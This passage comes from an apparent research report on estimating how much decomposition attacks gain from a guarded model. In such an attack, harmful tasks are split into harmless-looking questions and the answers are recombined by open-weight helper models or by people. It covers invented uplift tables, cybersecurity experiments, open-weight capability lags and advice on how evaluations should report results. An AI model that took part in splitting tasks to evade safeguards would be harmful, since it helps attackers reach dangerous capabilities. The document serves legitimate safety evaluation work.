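Each of these burdens honest users, for example by reducing their privacy or slowing their access. Brown and colleagues suggest that the identity checks banks must carry out could serve as a model, and that providers may want to make disposable accounts harder to get. Repeatedly setting up accounts takes effort and can look suspicious, so even imperfect identity checks could lower s, mainly for attackers with little time or money.

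A provider's records therefore contain good evidence about s and some about q, but little about c or e when the joining happens elsewhere. To estimate uplift, a provider has to test combiners itself or rely on someone who has.

### Open-weight models as a moving baseline

An attacker can use an open-weight model to attempt the whole task, which gives a value for b, or to join answers from the guarded model, which affects c. A better open-weight model raises both b and c, so its effect on uplift isn't obvious.

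The next table, again with invented inputs, covers a novice who has a helper model join the answers. The guarded model and the novice's practical skill are the same as before, so s is 0.9, q is 0.85 and e is 0.1. The helper doesn't refuse anything.

| Helper model | Chance that its own answers are right | c | Chance with the best alternative (b) | Chance with the guarded model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
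| Weak | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| Medium | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.038 | 0.023 |
| Strong | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.056 | 0.061 | 0.005 |

The weak helper is worse than the alternative the novice already had, so b stays at 0.002. The medium helper joins answers fairly well but lacks the knowledge to do the task alone, so the guarded model adds the most here. The strong helper can do nearly as well without the guarded model. As the helper gets stronger, uplift rises and then falls, but the novice's chance of success keeps rising, from 0.8% to 6.1%. A developer that finds falling uplift can therefore conclude that its own model adds less than before, but not that the task has become safer.

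The last row resembles one of Brown and colleagues' biology results, in which Qwen3-235B gained nothing from GPT-5. A cybersecurity experiment by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues is closer to the middle row. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b solved none of a set of hard security exercises by itself, but it solved 36.7–40.0% when it directed agents running on the stronger GPT-5.2, none of which had the full task.

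However, when gpt-oss-120b worked alone, it used a simpler software framework, which may account for some of the gain. A checking tool also tested periodically whether the exercise was solved, so the helper did not have to do one of the combiner's hardest jobs. The baseline of zero applies only to this helper. On Epoch AI's general capability index, gpt-oss-120b scores 141, Kimi K2.6 scores 152 and GPT-5.2 scores 154. An attacker using Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released the month before the paper, might have solved some of the exercises without GPT-5.2 and might also have coordinated the agents better.

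Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones vary by subject and test. The October 2026 figure comes from *Open-weight models*, a page that collects Epoch AI's results.

| Source and date | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI), July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
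| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

AISI had measured a lag of 6–10 months through most of 2025, so the gap in cybersecurity had narrowed on its tests. Epoch AI's later figure covers a newer model, GLM-5.3, and a different set of tests, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again. These results give little reason to expect b to stay constant. Even if the lag never changes, the model an attacker can download improves as fast as the closed models did half a year earlier.

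The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity at its release, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. A lag of a few months can therefore allow substantial uplift, especially after a sudden advance. AISI observed such an advance in two closed models in April 2026 and cautions that its figures don't predict whether open-weight models will match it.

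The lag may also be longer for the combiner's work than for single questions. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on narrow tasks, but only matched one released almost seven months earlier on long simulated attacks. In a 32-step exercise, it kept pace with the newer Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the technical skill for the next step or had trouble sustaining a long plan. If planning was the problem, c may improve more slowly than the helper's own answers. AISI treats the long exercises as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also says its cybersecurity results don't support inferences about other capabilities, so an evaluator can't use them to set b for a biology task.

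For some tasks, the attacker may no longer need a guarded model. Epoch AI reported in late October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases before users received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. An attacker who can do this with a downloaded model gains nothing by splitting the same task for a guarded model, unless the guarded model is cheaper or faster.

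Speed can be an advantage even when two models are equally capable. Brown and colleagues give the example of an attacker whose computer produces one word fragment a second, while the provider's hardware produces 100. A guarded model may also come with search tools or private data that a downloaded copy lacks. But the attacker's own model is often cheaper. In AISI's long exercises, one run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the last two being open-weight models. A cheap model lets an attacker try many times, which raises b if the attacker can recognise a success.

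Better models might eventually raise e as well. Epoch AI tests whether models can reason about furniture assembly from photographs, and the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. Open-weight models were about seven months behind. A model that can spot a misplaced panel in a photograph could help a novice during a physical job. But the test covers only 60 photographs of three pieces of furniture, and no one had to build anything with the model's advice.

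### What an evaluation should report

A success rate is hard to interpret as uplift without four further pieces of information.

An evaluation report should say who or what combined the answers and what knowledge they brought to the task. If a model combined them, the report should also give the model's exact version and say whether it chose how to split the task. Testing at least two combiners of different strength shows how much the result depends on the combiner.

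As a baseline, evaluators should test the same combiner without the guarded model, after removing any refusals that an attacker could remove. They should also test the best alternative available at the time and give the date, since a baseline from six months ago may be too low. Reporting the success rates with and without the guarded model lets readers calculate the difference and the ratio.

A report of an uplift estimate should say whether anyone checked the result as a whole, because correct parts can still conflict and a checklist that gives partial credit may not reveal it. Sun and colleagues count an attack as successful once the attacker has received every piece, so their success rate measures only s. While choosing their tasks, they had an unguarded 35-billion-parameter model split 491 of them and join the answers. In 262 cases (53%), every piece and the finished program passed their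 tests, and they kept only those tasks. Their later success rate of 99% or more therefore applies to tasks they already knew the combiner could finish. The report should also say whether the attacker had access to the check, because a real attacker might not.

Writing an answer, changing a simulated system and making a physical product require different amounts of skill. If nobody put the result into practice, the evaluation provides no evidence about e, and its success rate can't be used as the attacker's chance of completing a physical task.

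The table applies these questions to five of the strongest studies.

| Study | Combiner | Baseline | Checked as a whole? | Carried out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, biology questions | Qwen2.5-7B or one of four larger open-weight models | The same model alone | Yes, but only as a choice among four options | No |
| Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, security exercises | gpt-oss-120b | The same model alone, in a simpler framework | Yes, with a checking tool | Yes, in practice exercises |
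| Sun and colleagues, programming tasks | An unguarded 35-billion-parameter model | The same model alone | Yes when choosing tasks, but not in the main success rate | Yes, as code in a closed environment |
| DecompBench, agent tasks | Software agents, through a shared simulated workplace | A small unguarded model, given only whole tasks | Yes | Yes, in simulation |
| The 2025 laboratory trial | Novices with full access to models | Novices with the internet only | Yes | Yes, by hand |

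Researchers could test human combiners on a harmless task, such as building the garden shed. One group would get a complete plan from a model, another would get only separate answers from the same model, and a third would use books and websites. If the plan and the separate answers were equally accurate, dividing the second group's success rate by the first group's would give an estimate of c. The third group would supply b.
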